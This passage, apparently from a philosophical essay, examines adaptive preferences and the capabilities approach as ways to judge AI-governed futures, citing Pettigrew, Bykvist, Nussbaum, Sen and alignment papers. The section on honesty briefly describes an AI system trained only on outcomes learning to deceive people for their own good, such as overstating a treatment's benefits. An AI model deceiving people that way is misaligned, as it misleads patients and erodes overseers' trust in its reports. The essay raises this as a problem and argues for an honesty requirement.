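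This rule narrowly favors the AI world. Marta scores the present world 8 while living in it and would score the AI world 9 while living there. Her present score of 3 for the AI world and her later score of 4 for the present world don't count, because she isn't living in the world she is scoring.

Bykvist's rule also helps with another of Harman's cases. Mary has four children and barely enough money to support them. A fifth child would make her and the other four considerably worse off, but she would love the child so much that she would be gladder to have had it than she would ever be to have stopped at four. Bykvist's rule depends on how she would rate her whole life, and she could rate it lower with a fifth child despite being gladder of that choice. Pollsters in an AI world should therefore ask people how good their lives are, and treat that as a different question from whether they are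 glad the change happened.

But the rule can't settle whether to trust the contented dependants. Bykvist assumes that everyone's attitudes have been "laundered", meaning they are already rational, autonomous and authentic, but people would disagree about whether the dependants' attitudes are autonomous. He also assumes that a person feels the same about her life throughout it, which excludes a Marta who spends ten miserable years under AI before she comes to like it. Moreno (2025) disputes Bykvist's solution for attitudes that change over time and argues that well-being over time lacks a single unified concept and has to be split into separate questions. If so, a future could be good for Marta by her later standards and bad by her present ones, and there might be nothing further to find out.

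### Adding up the selves

The obvious compromise is to count both Martas. Let *w* be the weight on her present self, between 0 and 1, and give the rest to her later self. The totals are:

- present world: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
- AI world: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.5. If her present self gets a weight of 0.6, the present world wins by 6.4 to 5.4. At 0.4, the AI world wins by 6.6 to 5.6.

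In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) defends a more careful version of this sum. He compares a person to a corporation made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self decides for them all, using her current beliefs about what will happen but a weighted average of all the selves' values. Past selves' values can count too, though Marta's example leaves them out.

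Unlike in the simple sum, in Pettigrew's version each self scores only the world it would actually live in. He gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She scores police work 3 now but would come to score it 10, because the job would teach her to value conformity. She scores conservation 5 and would continue to do so, because that job wouldn't change her values. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police as long as her present self has a weight below 5/7.

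Marta would give the present world a 4 after thirty years under AI. If the country keeps human rule, she will never have that experience and will presumably go on scoring the present world 8. The comparison is then 8 against 9 − 6*w*, and the AI world wins only if *w* is below 1/6. The 4 belongs in the sum only if her values would change anyway, for example because AI companions and AI-made films altered her tastes while people still governed the country.

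Pettigrew and Bykvist agree that it doesn't matter whether people end up wishing they had chosen differently. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a scientist offers you two menus. The first serves lemon sorbet and comes with a pill that makes you love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves chocolate ice cream and comes with a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You will prefer chocolate either way, but the first menu is obviously the better choice. Similarly, people in an AI world might have better lives than their grandparents did and still envy them.

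Pettigrew doesn't propose one correct value for *w*, but he suggests that the weight on another of your selves might depend on whether either of you has benefited from the other's sacrifices, on how many memories, beliefs and ways of thinking you share, and on how similar your values are. So the more an AI future would change Marta, the less her later approval would count. This gives some protection against a future she would approve of because it had erased everything she cares about, but it also gives less weight to her approval of a future that would change her greatly for the better.

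### Whether a 9 means the same to both selves

All these sums assume that the two Martas use the same scale. One way to measure how much a person values an outcome is to find the gamble between her best and worst outcomes that she considers as good as getting that outcome for certain. This puts all her outcomes on one scale, but it doesn't show whether her 9 is worth as much as someone else's, or as her own 9 thirty years earlier.

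Pettigrew rejects two ways of comparing the preferences of different selves, though he believes a related method works. The first is to score every self's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse nightmare, since the nightmare would become the new 0 and push up everything above it. The second is to have one person imagine being each self in turn and compare. But if Paul is right, Marta can't do this, because she can't imagine being the person she would become.

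The error could easily decide the result. Suppose life under AI makes Marta score lives more generously, so that she gives each one 2 points more than she would give an equally good life today. Her later scores should then be 7 and 2 instead of 9 and 4. In the simple sum, both totals fall by the same amount, so the choice still flips at 0.5. But under Pettigrew's rule only the AI world loses points. It can now score at most 7, so the present world wins whatever the weight. The same correction reverses Bykvist's verdict. One would especially expect generous scores from people who have learned to be content with little, so a pollster should be cautious about acting on a 9 from them.

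### When the later selves are other people

Most of the people who would live in an AI future are not later selves of anyone alive today. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between a later self and another person was less deep than it seems. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), he treats a person's identity over time as psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. If little connects someone to her earlier self, we may regard her almost as another person, and a promise her earlier self made may bind her less. Ruth in her third century might have little more in common with Ruth today than Nadia has with Marta.

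Even so, the weights need a different basis when the later preferences clearly belong to somebody else. Marta may perhaps give little weight to a future self whose values she dislikes, but she can't treat Nadia's life as less important because Nadia will disagree with her. If connection can't set the weights, the natural alternative is to count everyone equally. With one present generation and nine later ones of the same size, *w* is 0.1. If every later generation rated the worlds as Marta's later self does, the AI world would score 8.4 under Pettigrew's rule and the present one 8. With more later generations, present preferences would count for even less.

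That looks fair to Nadia, but she will exist only if people choose the AI future. If they don't, Marta will have different grandchildren, who may be just as fond of human rule. The approving majority would therefore exist only because of the decision it is supposed to justify. A government that counted later approval at full value could justify almost any future by ensuring that the people in it would like it, as Huxley's state does.

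A milder version of this problem arises with nudges, the small changes governments use to steer people's choices without forcing them. Originally, a nudge was considered legitimate if it left people better off by their own judgment. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a worry that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about this test. A nudge may lead someone into an experience that changes her values, and she may then approve of the nudge only because it changed them.

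Marta can reasonably gamble with her own future, like the dying patient who accepts an untested treatment. But if she votes for an arrangement that nobody can undo, she also gambles with the future of Nadia, who may turn out to be one of the few who hate it. If later people can reverse the choice, they can at least act on their own judgment.

### Whether our ancestors would have been wrong about us

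Defenders of radical futures often argue that people of a thousand years ago would have hated our world, and would have been wrong. Karnofsky is more cautious. He suspects that our world would have sounded like a dystopia to them, but thinks it is probably much better than theirs on the whole. If he is right, our dislike of an AI future may not be strong evidence against it.

The first half of this is a guess. Nobody surveyed people in the eleventh century, and a villager might have been delighted by the food and troubled only by the empty churches. The second half has a more serious weakness, because we are judging today's world to be better after being formed by it. We would probably approve of it whether or not it was better, just as Nadia would approve of hers.

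Mond uses the same argument in *Brave New World*. In a scene that Karnofsky quotes, a student remembers having to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted, and calls the feeling horrible. Mond tells the students that their ancestors were too "stupid and short-sighted" to accept when reformers first offered to free them from such emotions. If later generations' approval were enough to justify a change their ancestors would have refused, Mond would be right too.

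The argument also relies on one example, which turned out well by our standards. A villager in 1026 would presumably also have hated a description of a twentieth-century police state, and she would have been right. Her dislike of strange worlds might have been a good guide in some cases but not in others.

A much stronger version of the argument would rely on gains that our ancestors would have recognised by their own standards. A mother in 1026 had a good chance of burying a child, which most parents today never do. She didn't need modern values to want her children to live, so we can judge this gain by her preferences, which our world did not shape.

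She might still reject our world as a whole. If she believed that people who stop praying lose their souls, she might think that having healthy children was not nearly worth it if they never prayed. But then she and a modern unbeliever would disagree about whether souls are at risk, and neither could settle that by pointing to how the other was brought up.

Marta can sort Nadia's reasons in the same way. Suppose Nadia would approve of the AI world because no child dies of leukaemia, nobody goes hungry, and she is relieved never to have to vote. Marta already counts the first two as gains, so she should give weight to Nadia's approval to the extent that it rests on them. The third is a gain only for someone whose preferences have already changed.

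Marta has to look at the losses too, because Huxley's world offers gains anyone would recognise. When John says he wants poetry, danger and freedom, Mond replies that John is claiming the right to have cancer, typhoid and too little to eat. John says he claims them all. He presumably knows typhoid is bad, but he thinks the citizens have given up too much to be rid of it.

Counting only the gains that people already recognise would favour the present in one respect, because it leaves out goods that nobody has experienced. Bostrom and Ord's *Australopithecus* tribe could not have listed music among the reasons to become more intelligent. If an AI future offers large gains and few losses by Marta's own standards, she has a good reason to accept it that doesn't depend on Nadia's approval. If it doesn't, it could still be better than she can see, but showing that would require a standard that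 doesn't depend on either woman's approval.

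## Comparing AI futures by what people would be able to do and be

Nadia, who grew up under AI rule, has never voted and doesn't want to. Marta thinks that is a loss, and Nadia thinks it is a relief. Someone who trusted neither woman's feelings could ask whether Nadia could vote if she wanted to. If she could, she has a freedom she isn't using. If nobody in her country can vote, she lacks that freedom, even if she doesn't miss it.

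The capabilities approach, which Sen began and Nussbaum developed, compares societies by what each person in them is able to do and be. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in politics or being healthy. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not she uses it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, illustrates the difference with Gandhi, who was as hungry as a famine victim when he fasted in protest against British rule in India, but could have eaten.

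Sen and Nussbaum both think governments should secure capabilities and let adults decide which ones to use. On this view, some of the earlier questions about Ruth would be less pressing. If her government made it possible for her to live for centuries and to stop at any time, she would have the capability and could turn down the extra years without anyone having to find out whether her preference was adaptive.

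Capabilities are harder to observe than functionings. If most people in a district vote, they evidently can. Nussbaum concedes in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that in practice it is hard to find out whether people have a capability except by seeing them use it. In a country where nobody votes, an observer would have to look at the laws and at what happens to people who try to vote.

### From an equal income to real freedom

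Many proposals for life after AGI promise everyone an equal income. Sen argues that people with equal means can have very different freedoms, for four reasons:

- Bodies differ. A man who can't walk must spend more than his neighbour to get around.
- Services and communities differ. The same income goes further in a town with a good public hospital and helpful neighbours.
- Surroundings differ, for example in climate, disease and crime.
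- People's needs depend on what others have. Adam Smith observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on what other people wear.

AI might remove much of the difference in the first three, but abundance alone would not remove the fourth. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such visions on the EA Forum, notes that positional goods stay zero-sum even when other goods are abundant. These are goods, such as the best house on a street, that one person can have only if others don't.

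Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's trained abilities, from combined capabilities, which are those abilities together with the conditions for using them. Some governments educate people well enough to argue about politics but forbid them to do it, while others permit it but leave many people without the schooling they would need. Nussbaum adds that people can lose an ability they never have a chance to use. The contented dependants of the previous section have lost the skills to run a country, so a law allowing them to take over again would not by itself give them the combined capability to do so.

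### Ten capabilities and a minimum for each

Nussbaum starts from the idea of human dignity, which she admits is vague, and asks what a life worthy of it requires. Her answer is a list of ten central capabilities. In brief, a person should be able to have:

1. **Life:** a life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health:** good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** free movement, safety from violence, and choice about sex and having children.
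4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** the use of her mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression.
5. **Emotions:** love, grief and justified anger, without fear blighting her life.
6. **Practical reason:** her own idea of a good life and the chance to plan for it.
7. **Affiliation:** a life with other people, as their equal.
8. **Other species:** a relationship with animals, plants and nature.
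9. **Play:** laughter and recreation.
10. **Control over her environment:** a part in political decisions, and the right to hold property and seek work on equal terms.

A just society, in her view, brings every citizen up to a threshold in all ten capabilities. She leaves open how it should distribute anything above the threshold. Each country sets its own thresholds, which should be high enough to demand effort but not impossible to meet. Housing need only be decent and ample, but political and religious liberty must be equal. Giving women half as many votes as men would insult them, however much influence those votes gave them.

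According to Nussbaum (2014), the presence of the capabilities in a society also prevents pessimistic adaptive preferences and encourages people to hope for more.

### A fixed list or public argument

Sen has named many capabilities that matter, including being well nourished and taking part in public life, but he refuses to draw up a definitive list. One reason is that the right list, and the weight of each item, depends on the purpose of the comparison. He also thinks, on democratic grounds, that no theorist should "freeze" a list for all societies and all time, regardless of what their citizens come to understand and value. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warns against building a "mausoleum" for a "fixed and final" list. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, even deny that his idea of justice is a theory of capabilities.

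In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) replies that a general appeal to freedom is too vague. Factory owners value the freedom to pollute, and some employers have valued the freedom to turn away black applicants. Other freedoms, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, are trivial. She argues that we have to specify which freedoms justice requires. She keeps her list of capabilities open to revision and words it abstractly so that each country can fill in the details.

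Jansson (2015) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen's alternative isn't neutral about values either, because it treats public deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about whether it is.

Public argument also has a particular weakness in judging AI futures. Robeyns warns in LibreTexts that people with low expectations may leave a capability off a democratically chosen list because they think it is out of reach. A panel today might not think to list freedom from having to work for a living, and Nadia's generation might leave out voting. Discussion corrects such gaps best when someone taking part has lived differently, and in these two cases nobody would have.

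Sen's warning still applies to any list from 2011 that people use to judge life in 2080. As a sensible compromise, a panel could treat Nussbaum's list as a draft and add or remove an entry only when someone gives a reason the others can examine.

### Three invented worlds

A panel could then compare AI futures in five steps:

1. Agree on the list, and write down the reason for each entry.
2. Set a threshold for each entry.
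3. Describe each world in enough detail to tell who would fall below a threshold.
4. Record the shortfalls separately, without letting plenty of one thing make up for a lack of another.
5. Ask whether people's freedoms are secure or depend on someone's goodwill.

Suppose the panel is comparing three countries. In the first, an AI system provides everyone with a home, good food and excellent medical care. It also makes all the laws. People may say, read and believe what they like, and the system often acts on their complaints, but nobody can overrule it or remove it. In the second country, people govern themselves and use AI as a tool. Most work for a living, and some can't afford a decent home or a doctor. In the third, people also govern themselves, but AI does nearly all the work, and the constitution gives every adult an equal share of what the AI produces.

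The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of people who fall below each threshold.

| Capability | AI rule with abundance | Human rule with scarcity | Human rule with abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bodily health | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Bodily integrity | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Senses, imagination and thought | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Emotions | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Practical reason | 0 | 10 | 0 |
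| Affiliation | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Other species | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Play | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Political control | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Property | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Seeking work on equal terms | Hardly any paid jobs | 6 | Hardly any paid jobs |
| Who could take these freedoms away? | The AI system, and nobody could stop it | Employers and voters, within limits that courts enforce | Voters, by a slow constitutional process |

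Adding up each column is an unreliable way to compare the two countries, because the totals depend on how the panel divided the rows. Without the row on work, the total is 100 for AI rule and 89 for human rule with scarcity, so AI rule looks worse. But if the panel had divided bodily health into food, housing and medical care, and the same 12% lacked all three, the total for human rule with scarcity would rise to 113. AI rule would then look better, even though nothing in either country had changed.

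Nussbaum's deeper reason for not adding is that if each person is entitled to the ten capabilities as a matter of justice, then anyone who lacks one has been wronged, and other people's comforts don't cancel that wrong. She calls a choice tragic when every option wrongs somebody. Sen thinks such options often can't be ranked, but Nussbaum thinks they sometimes can, since one wrong may be clearly worse than another. If half the people in the second country were starving, for example, the panel could reasonably prefer AI rule and still consider it unjust.

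People facing a tragic choice should also look for another option. Poor parents in India often kept their children out of school because the family needed their wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and Nussbaum reports that this nearly eliminated illiteracy there. A panel struggling to choose between AI rule with abundance and human rule with scarcity should ask what prevents human rule with abundance.

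That third country does at least as well as AI rule in every row only because I gave it zeros. Elected governments make mistakes, and if those mistakes left 2% of people exposed to violence that the AI system would have prevented, no country would be best in every row. The panel would then have to argue about which shortfall was worse.

### Satisfied and still below the threshold

Even if everyone under AI rule were delighted with it, the table would still show 100% of them below the threshold for political control, because it doesn't measure satisfaction. Nussbaum points out that many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and that some would want to be paid to use it. She still counts that right as a basic entitlement, but not a motorcyclist's freedom to ride without a helmet, however much he would pay for it.

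People can support a right to take part in politics without wanting to use it. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, think it wrong to take part in political life, but Nussbaum says they support other citizens' right to vote. Nadia could take the same view. It still counts against her country that she could not take part if she changed her mind, and that a neighbour who cared more about politics could not either.

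The zeros for practical reason and affiliation are also debatable. Nussbaum thinks these two capabilities should be part of all the others. She says people who are well fed but have no say in planning their health and nutrition are "being taken care of the way we take care of infants". Nadia plans her own life, so the comparison with infants goes too far, but it fits everything her country decides collectively.

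Sen's example of Natasha suggests that the problem may be worse than the table shows. Natasha has already decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom by forcing her. The AI system could likewise violate people's freedom by imposing laws they would have passed themselves. Sen concludes that we can't fully judge whether a process is fair by looking only at capabilities. He also notes that women tend to live longer than men who receive the same medical care. If all that mattered was an equal capability to live long, doctors would have to give men more care than women with the same illness. An AI system that governed only by the numbers in a table might do something similar.

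A critic could correctly object that AI rule fails only because Nussbaum put political control on the list, so that entry needs a defence. She says a defender of an entry can't just appeal to dignity, but has to show how the entry relates to people's other entitlements. The usual defence of the vote, that governments neglect people who can't vote, doesn't apply in this invented country because the AI system neglects nobody. The panel would need to argue either that self-government is part of what makes people's lives good, or that everything else they have is less safe without it.

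### Freedoms that depend on goodwill

Nussbaum borrows the idea of capability security from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's book *Disadvantage*, which argues that people need to be able to count on keeping a capability. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. Her brothers lent her money, which gave her a home and a living, but they could have called in the loan or turned her out at any time. A loan from a women's organisation later made both more secure, because she could keep them as long as she worked regularly and made the payments.

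People under AI rule would depend on the AI system's goodwill, as Vasanti once depended on her brothers'. The system may be kinder than any brother, but if it changed its policy they could do nothing about it. Even a strike would give them no leverage, since the system wouldn't need their work. They would not be secure just because they felt safe, since Nussbaum says that a government has not provided security if it merely "bewitches" people into believing in it.

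Human rule doesn't guarantee security either. In the third country, a majority might vote to stop paying an unpopular minority its share. A constitution that is hard to amend would help, though Nussbaum adds that people also need courts they can use and judges they have reason to trust. The panel should also ask who physically controls the machines, because a court order offers little protection if the people running the machines can ignore it.

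Some visions of the future rely on a right to leave, so that nobody can trap others in their idea of utopia. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that whoever enforces this right must be able to overrule everybody else, and nobody can leave the enforcer's reach. Every world therefore requires some trust, and the panel can only ask how much trust it requires and what people could do if that trust were misplaced.

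I find the argument from security more convincing than the argument that nobody can live a dignified life without political control. But the security argument would be far weaker if people had proof that the AI system would never act against them. Anyone who still objected to AI rule would have to think that governing ourselves matters for its own sake.

### Entries written for a world of work and short lives

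Nussbaum wrote her list in a world of scarcity, paid work, short lives and human rule, and those circumstances may have shaped it just as Marta's shaped her preferences. A panel can check each entry by examining the reason for it. Nussbaum gives two reasons for including play. The first is that many women work all day at a job and then do all the housework, which keeps them from much else in life. That reason would no longer apply if machines did both kinds of work. Her second reason is that play is part of a worthwhile life, which would be just as true in a world of abundance.

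The entries on emotions, practical reason, affiliation and other species need little change, since none of them depends on goods being scarce or people having jobs. The entry on thought includes literacy and basic training in mathematics and science. In a country that AI helps to run, people might need a much better education to understand and question its decisions, so the threshold would rise even though the entry stayed the same.

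The entry on life refers to a normal length, which depends on medicine. Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) accepts that the list changes with technology and with what people can reasonably expect. On this view, a list from five hundred years ago would rightly have required less. The panel could make the entry more general by replacing "normal length" with "as long as one's society could enable everyone to live". That might mean about eighty-five years in a rich country today and three hundred after AGI. If the panel instead set the threshold at exactly the present average, it would face the reversal test, as Ruth did.

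The entry on work is harder to restate. Nussbaum includes the right to "seek employment on an equal basis with others". She insists that a right on paper is not a capability, so she could hardly accept the literal reading, on which a jobless society grants this right because everyone's chance of finding a job is equally close to zero. Besides the job itself, the entry seems to protect at least a living that doesn't depend on anyone's favour and recognition from the people one works with. A more general version could be "being able to support oneself without anyone's favour, and to do things with others that they value".

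If the more general version leaves nothing out, human rule with abundance does at least as well as human rule with scarcity in every row of the table. But if a paid job provides something that nothing else could, abundance has a drawback that the more general version omits.

The panel can't choose a wording for political control without taking a side between two reasonable views. Someone might propose replacing it with "having one's interests count equally in public decisions", which sounds more general and has no obvious link to the present. AI rule would pass under that wording. A defender of the change could say that people without votes have nearly always had their interests neglected, so nobody needed to distinguish between voting and fair treatment until a machine could provide fair treatment without the vote. Marta would reply that the new wording leaves out what she cares about, because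 it concerns what others do for her and not what she can do.

The list may also have gaps. Nobody before AI needed protection from a machine that had enough information about them to steer their opinions. Freedom of thought may cover this protection, but a panel might prefer to list it separately.

### Telling people what they should be able to do

Sen writes of the lives people have "reason to value". In *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire, Whatever We Might Desire* (2006), the economist Robert Sugden worries that such phrases let theorists or governments replace people's own desires with a judgment about what people ought to desire. He would instead value people's opportunities to get whatever they might turn out to want.

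According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar makes a related criticism: Nussbaum relies too heavily on her own account of the good to justify the list, and should rely more on a fair procedure. Nussbaum does say that, because preferences may be distorted, the quality of an argument matters more than the number of its supporters, which raises the question of who judges the quality.

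Nussbaum replies that people can turn down any opportunity on the list, and that the list includes freedom of speech and conscience, which protects people who reject the rest of it. She also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She would try to persuade other countries to adopt it, and would consider sanctions or force only for grave crimes against humanity. Finally, she argues that a government that gives people what they say they want has also taken a position on what matters, because it has decided to trust those wants.

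The reply about opportunities works well for a longer life, since Ruth can refuse one without affecting anybody else, but less well for a form of government, which everyone in a country has to share. If nearly all of Nadia's neighbours want the AI system to rule, someone who insists on human control is denying them what they want.

People could partly avoid this problem by keeping the power to govern and voting each year to let the AI system make every decision. Their daily lives would be much the same as Nadia's, but they would still have political control as long as they kept the skills, information and practical means to end the arrangement. This would satisfy everyone except those who want to give up control permanently, perhaps because they fear what their fellow citizens might do with it. Nussbaum says almost everyone who uses the capabilities approach would ban slavery even if a majority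 favoured it and the slaves had agreed to it. She would presumably be just as reluctant to let people give up political control permanently.

### People who have never had the freedom

Barnes, who defended disabled people's contentment with their bodies, also objected to how Nussbaum uses her list of central capabilities. If being able to use one's senses is on the list, a deaf woman who is happy to be deaf seems to prefer a life without a central good, so Nussbaum would have to treat her preference as adaptive and ignore it. This reasoning looks circular, because people would have a say in the list only if they already valued what was on it.

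Begon tries to avoid the circularity by separating two meanings of "adaptive preference". Such a preference may be a poor guide to what would benefit the person, or to what she and others are entitled to. A widow in Sen's example who went hungry so her children could eat may have made the best choice she had, but her acceptance of hunger is no reason to give widows less food. One can therefore disregard such a preference when deciding what people are owed, without calling anyone irrational.

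For questions of entitlement, Begon asks whether the person formed her preference while lacking the capability she rejects. To pass this test, she must have had the opportunity, but she doesn't have to value it. Begon denies that most disabled people fail. Using one's senses need not mean using all five, and when deaf people lack things like good schooling or access to jobs, it is often because hearing people have arranged society for themselves. But some conditions, such as chronic pain and severe paralysis, take away central capabilities whatever society does.

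On Begon's test, Nadia's opinion that voting would add nothing to her life is no reason to take political control off the list, because she has never been able to vote, though she may be right. If Marta, who has voted for forty years, came to think voting worthless, the panel would have to take her view seriously. Their positions are reversed on other questions. Begon says that the preferences of people in the sixteenth century are an unreliable guide to what we should provide today. By the same reasoning, Marta's indifference to a secure income without work is weak evidence about what people should have once AI can provide it.

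The test has a drawback when applied to things nobody has yet had. It disqualifies people who reject an opportunity without having experienced it, but not people who embrace one they know equally little about. A panel using it to decide whether to add a life of several centuries to the list would ignore Ruth but count an enthusiast who has lived no longer than she has. Begon's test was for opportunities that people already widely regard as essential. When a new entry is proposed, its supporters and opponents should have to meet the same standard of evidence.

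The discussion of disability also shows that people can have the same capability by different means. A wheelchair can give a person mobility, and an AI adviser that explained bills and drafted letters might help someone take part in politics. Nussbaum allows a guardian to vote on behalf of a person with a severe cognitive disability, but only when the person can't develop enough ability to choose for herself. Nadia could develop that ability, so a supporter of AI rule couldn't use this exception to argue that an AI system should act as everyone's guardian.

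### Capabilities in research on AI

Most researchers who apply the capability approach to AI study systems that people build or use now. *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI* (2021) finds that most of the research it examines on human-robot interaction is not explicitly motivated by capabilities, and that the rest covers a narrow set of them, including harm prevention, social contact, education and health. An AI ruler could provide all of these and still leave people without political control.

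Two more recent papers start from Nussbaum's version of the approach. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) stresses that people should be able to choose which resources to use, how, and for what purpose. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her list of capabilities as one that people may extend but not shorten, since removing any entry would violate human dignity. Nussbaum herself allows deletions. A panel following the stricter reading could add protection against manipulation by AI but could not drop the right to seek employment, even in a country with no jobs.

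London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) is more useful for judging AI rule, although it wasn't written for that purpose. It models the ways an AI system can benefit someone, and distinguishes assistance from paternalism, coercion, domination and exploitation. In their view, a system assists a person only if it does more than make up for something she lacks and enables her to pursue projects that add to her real freedom or well-being. A panel could apply this to each thing the AI system does for Nadia. It assists her when it cures her illness and she goes back to building boats. But if it decides where her town may build a harbour and she can't contest the decision, it has power over her that she can't check, even if the harbour is in the right place.

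## Deciding how much weight a conditioned preference should get

Suppose a government asks a panel whether the public wants to keep paid work once AI can replace it. The panel has the results of the invented three-version poll, in which 62% chose paid work when the country already had it, 52% when the country was new, and 44% when the AI plan was already in place. The starting point influenced some answers, and the panel has to decide how much weight to give those answers.

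The weight a conditioned preference should get depends on how it is used. It can be evidence about which arrangement would be better for people, and it can also be a claim to a say in the decision. If Marta would have wanted the opposite had she grown up elsewhere, her preference is weaker evidence, but she has as much right to vote as anyone. A panel that discounts her answer as evidence needs a separate argument to discount her vote.

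### Six ways to treat the answer

| What to do | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count it in full | The choice mainly affects the person making it, or the preference has held up under the tests | Ruth turns down a treatment that would let her live for centuries |
| Report it as a range | The result changes with the starting point or the wording | "Between 44% and 62% chose paid work" |
| Ask again after information and discussion | People lacked facts or had never thought about the question | A citizens' panel learns how courts use AI and then answers again |
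| Let people try the arrangement | Experience would teach them something, and they can go back | AI makes a town's planning decisions for two years |
| Treat it as a veto on irreversible steps only | The preference may be mistaken, but ignoring it could do permanent harm | Opponents can block a permanent transfer of power to AI, but not a trial |
| Set it aside for an independent standard | It concerns something people have a right to and have never had | A government gives Nadia the vote although she hasn't asked for it |

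A panel can combine these. Ruth's refusal should count in full even if her preference is adaptive in Elster's sense, and her doctor can still ask her again in five years.

Setting a preference aside is the riskiest choice, but it is much safer when it adds an option than when it removes one. If a government had supplied clean water to the women of Andhra Pradesh before they asked for it, they could have kept using the old well. If a government abolished paid work because it thought people's attachment to jobs was a bias, the carpenter could not return to paid work.

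### Reporting a range

The panel should report that between 44% and 62% of respondents chose paid work, depending on which plan the country already had. It should not call either figure the public's verdict, because paid work has a majority in two versions of the poll but not in the third.

Averaging the three results gives about 53%, but that figure depends on which versions the pollster happened to write. With 385 people in each group, each result also has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 52% in the neutral version might not reflect a majority.

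One end of the range may suit a particular decision better. A country that already has paid work faces the choice described in the first version. If its people have good reasons, such as Cohen's, for protecting what they have, 62% is the more relevant figure. If support for paid work had ranged from 71% to 83% across the versions, the panel could say plainly that most people preferred it.

### The case for discounting

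The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that people having a preference is often not reason enough for a government to act on it. People's preferences depend partly on the laws and opportunities they already have, so a government that defers to them is partly deferring to its own earlier decisions. Sunstein thought a democratic government could override preferences people had formed because unjust conditions limited their opportunities. He also noted that people may support things as citizens that they don't choose as consumers, such as serious broadcasting they seldom watch.

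Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on human values, face a similar problem because many systems learn from people's choices and ratings. Gabriel warned that such systems could perpetuate existing discrimination. He considers having AI follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, but someone would then have to apply a "corrective lens" to what people actually want, and well-informed people can still want things that harm them.

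*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences that change because people learn something from preferences that adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. In the second case, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. The paper suggests treating expressed preferences as information about what matters, and combining them in whatever way suits the purpose. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over an AI system that wrote copyrighted stories, even if most users might enjoy it. In judging harm, the preferences of the people most exposed to it might count for more, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

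Kazeev and Phan (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that developers should train AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even where local preferences favour something else. One of their examples is the preference in parts of the Middle East for getting jobs through personal connections. They call such preferences "rational adaptations to extractive institutions" and warn that AI that helped people act on them would entrench those institutions.

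Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through connections, but people can report this practice and still hate it. Their case is better supported by the finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe was never justifiable. Their argument also has limited force for AI futures, because they would let AI follow local preferences where no outside benchmark makes one side correct, and that presumably includes how much people should work and how long they should live.

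### The case against

Election officials count every vote equally, however the voter formed a preference, so someone who votes as his father did has the same say as someone who has read every manifesto. If officials could give less weight to votes they considered conditioned, whoever decided which votes those were could control the result. Kazeev and Phan reply to a similar objection that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to overrule a majority.

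The charge of adaptation is also usually made by powerful people about weaker ones. In the classic cases, economists and philosophers were judging widows and brick carriers. Making the charge can be a way to avoid answering what the other person said. If a care company replaces nurses with machines and the residents object, the company can say that the residents will get used to it, and never find out what the nurses did that the machines don't.

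AI developers have a financial reason to call reluctance about AI a bias, because they will sell more if governments expect that reluctance to fade. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values". They doubt that any developer likely to succeed would build an AI system that served everyone impartially, since even developers with a social mission have to raise capital. To justify introducing a product before asking the public, a developer could also cite Laurin's finding that people warm to a policy once it takes effect. The reluctance may still be a bias, but someone with nothing to gain from the answer should test whether it is.

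Even a well-meaning adviser may be tempted to deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI system judged only by results would learn to do this, for example by overstating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They therefore want a requirement of honesty that good results can't override. A panel should accept the same requirement. It may tell Marta that most people in Stockholm came to support the congestion charges, but it should also tell her that Gothenburg voted against its own.

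Khader tries to avoid paternalism by involving the people concerned in the diagnosis. An outsider who suspects that someone's preference is adaptive has a reason to talk with that person, but not to act alone. Together they work out whether the preference conflicts with a good life, what keeps it in place and whether anything should change. For example, a home carer who prefers a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income could explain that her benefits once stopped for three months without warning.

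Kazeev and Phan likewise want developers to publish their minimum standards, with reasons, so that affected communities can challenge them. But many of the people affected by decisions about the next century, such as Nadia, don't exist yet and can't challenge those standards.

### Enthusiasm can be conditioned too

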